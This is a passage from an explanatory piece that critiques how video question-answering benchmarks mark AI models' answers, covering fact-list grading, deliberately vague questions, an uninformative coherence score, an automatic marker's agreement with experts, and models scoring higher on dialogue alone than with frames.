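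The marking depends on the list of facts, so a true detail that a viewer noticed on screen may count against an answer if neither the list nor the dialogue mentions it. Shaar and colleagues also make the questions vaguer on purpose, partly to remove characters' names. In their example, "What did Alex use as bait on the day his son was born?" becomes "What did he use as bait on an important day?", and the answer changes from his gold wedding ring to something precious. Without names, a model is less likely to recognise the film, but a vague question has more than one defensible answer, and a vague answer is easier to guess.

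They also scored coherence, meaning whether an answer contradicts or repeats itself. Every model averaged between 4.65 and 4.82 out of 5 on 118 questions, so the score couldn't separate the models.

Liu and colleagues compared their automatic marker with two experts on 110 answers. The marker's scores had a correlation of 0.758 with the experts' average, and the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.752 with each other. An average of two experts' scores is steadier than one expert's, so a third expert of the same quality would be expected to have a correlation of about 0.80 with that average. The marker is therefore slightly worse than a human expert, though 110 answers are too few to be sure. Correlation also doesn't show whether the marker is too generous to every answer.

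Removing the answer options doesn't fix questions that can be answered from one modality alone. When Shaar and colleagues gave models only the dialogue, most did better than when they also had the frames. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gained as much as 0.4 to 0.7 points on the five-point scales for relevance and factual accuracy.
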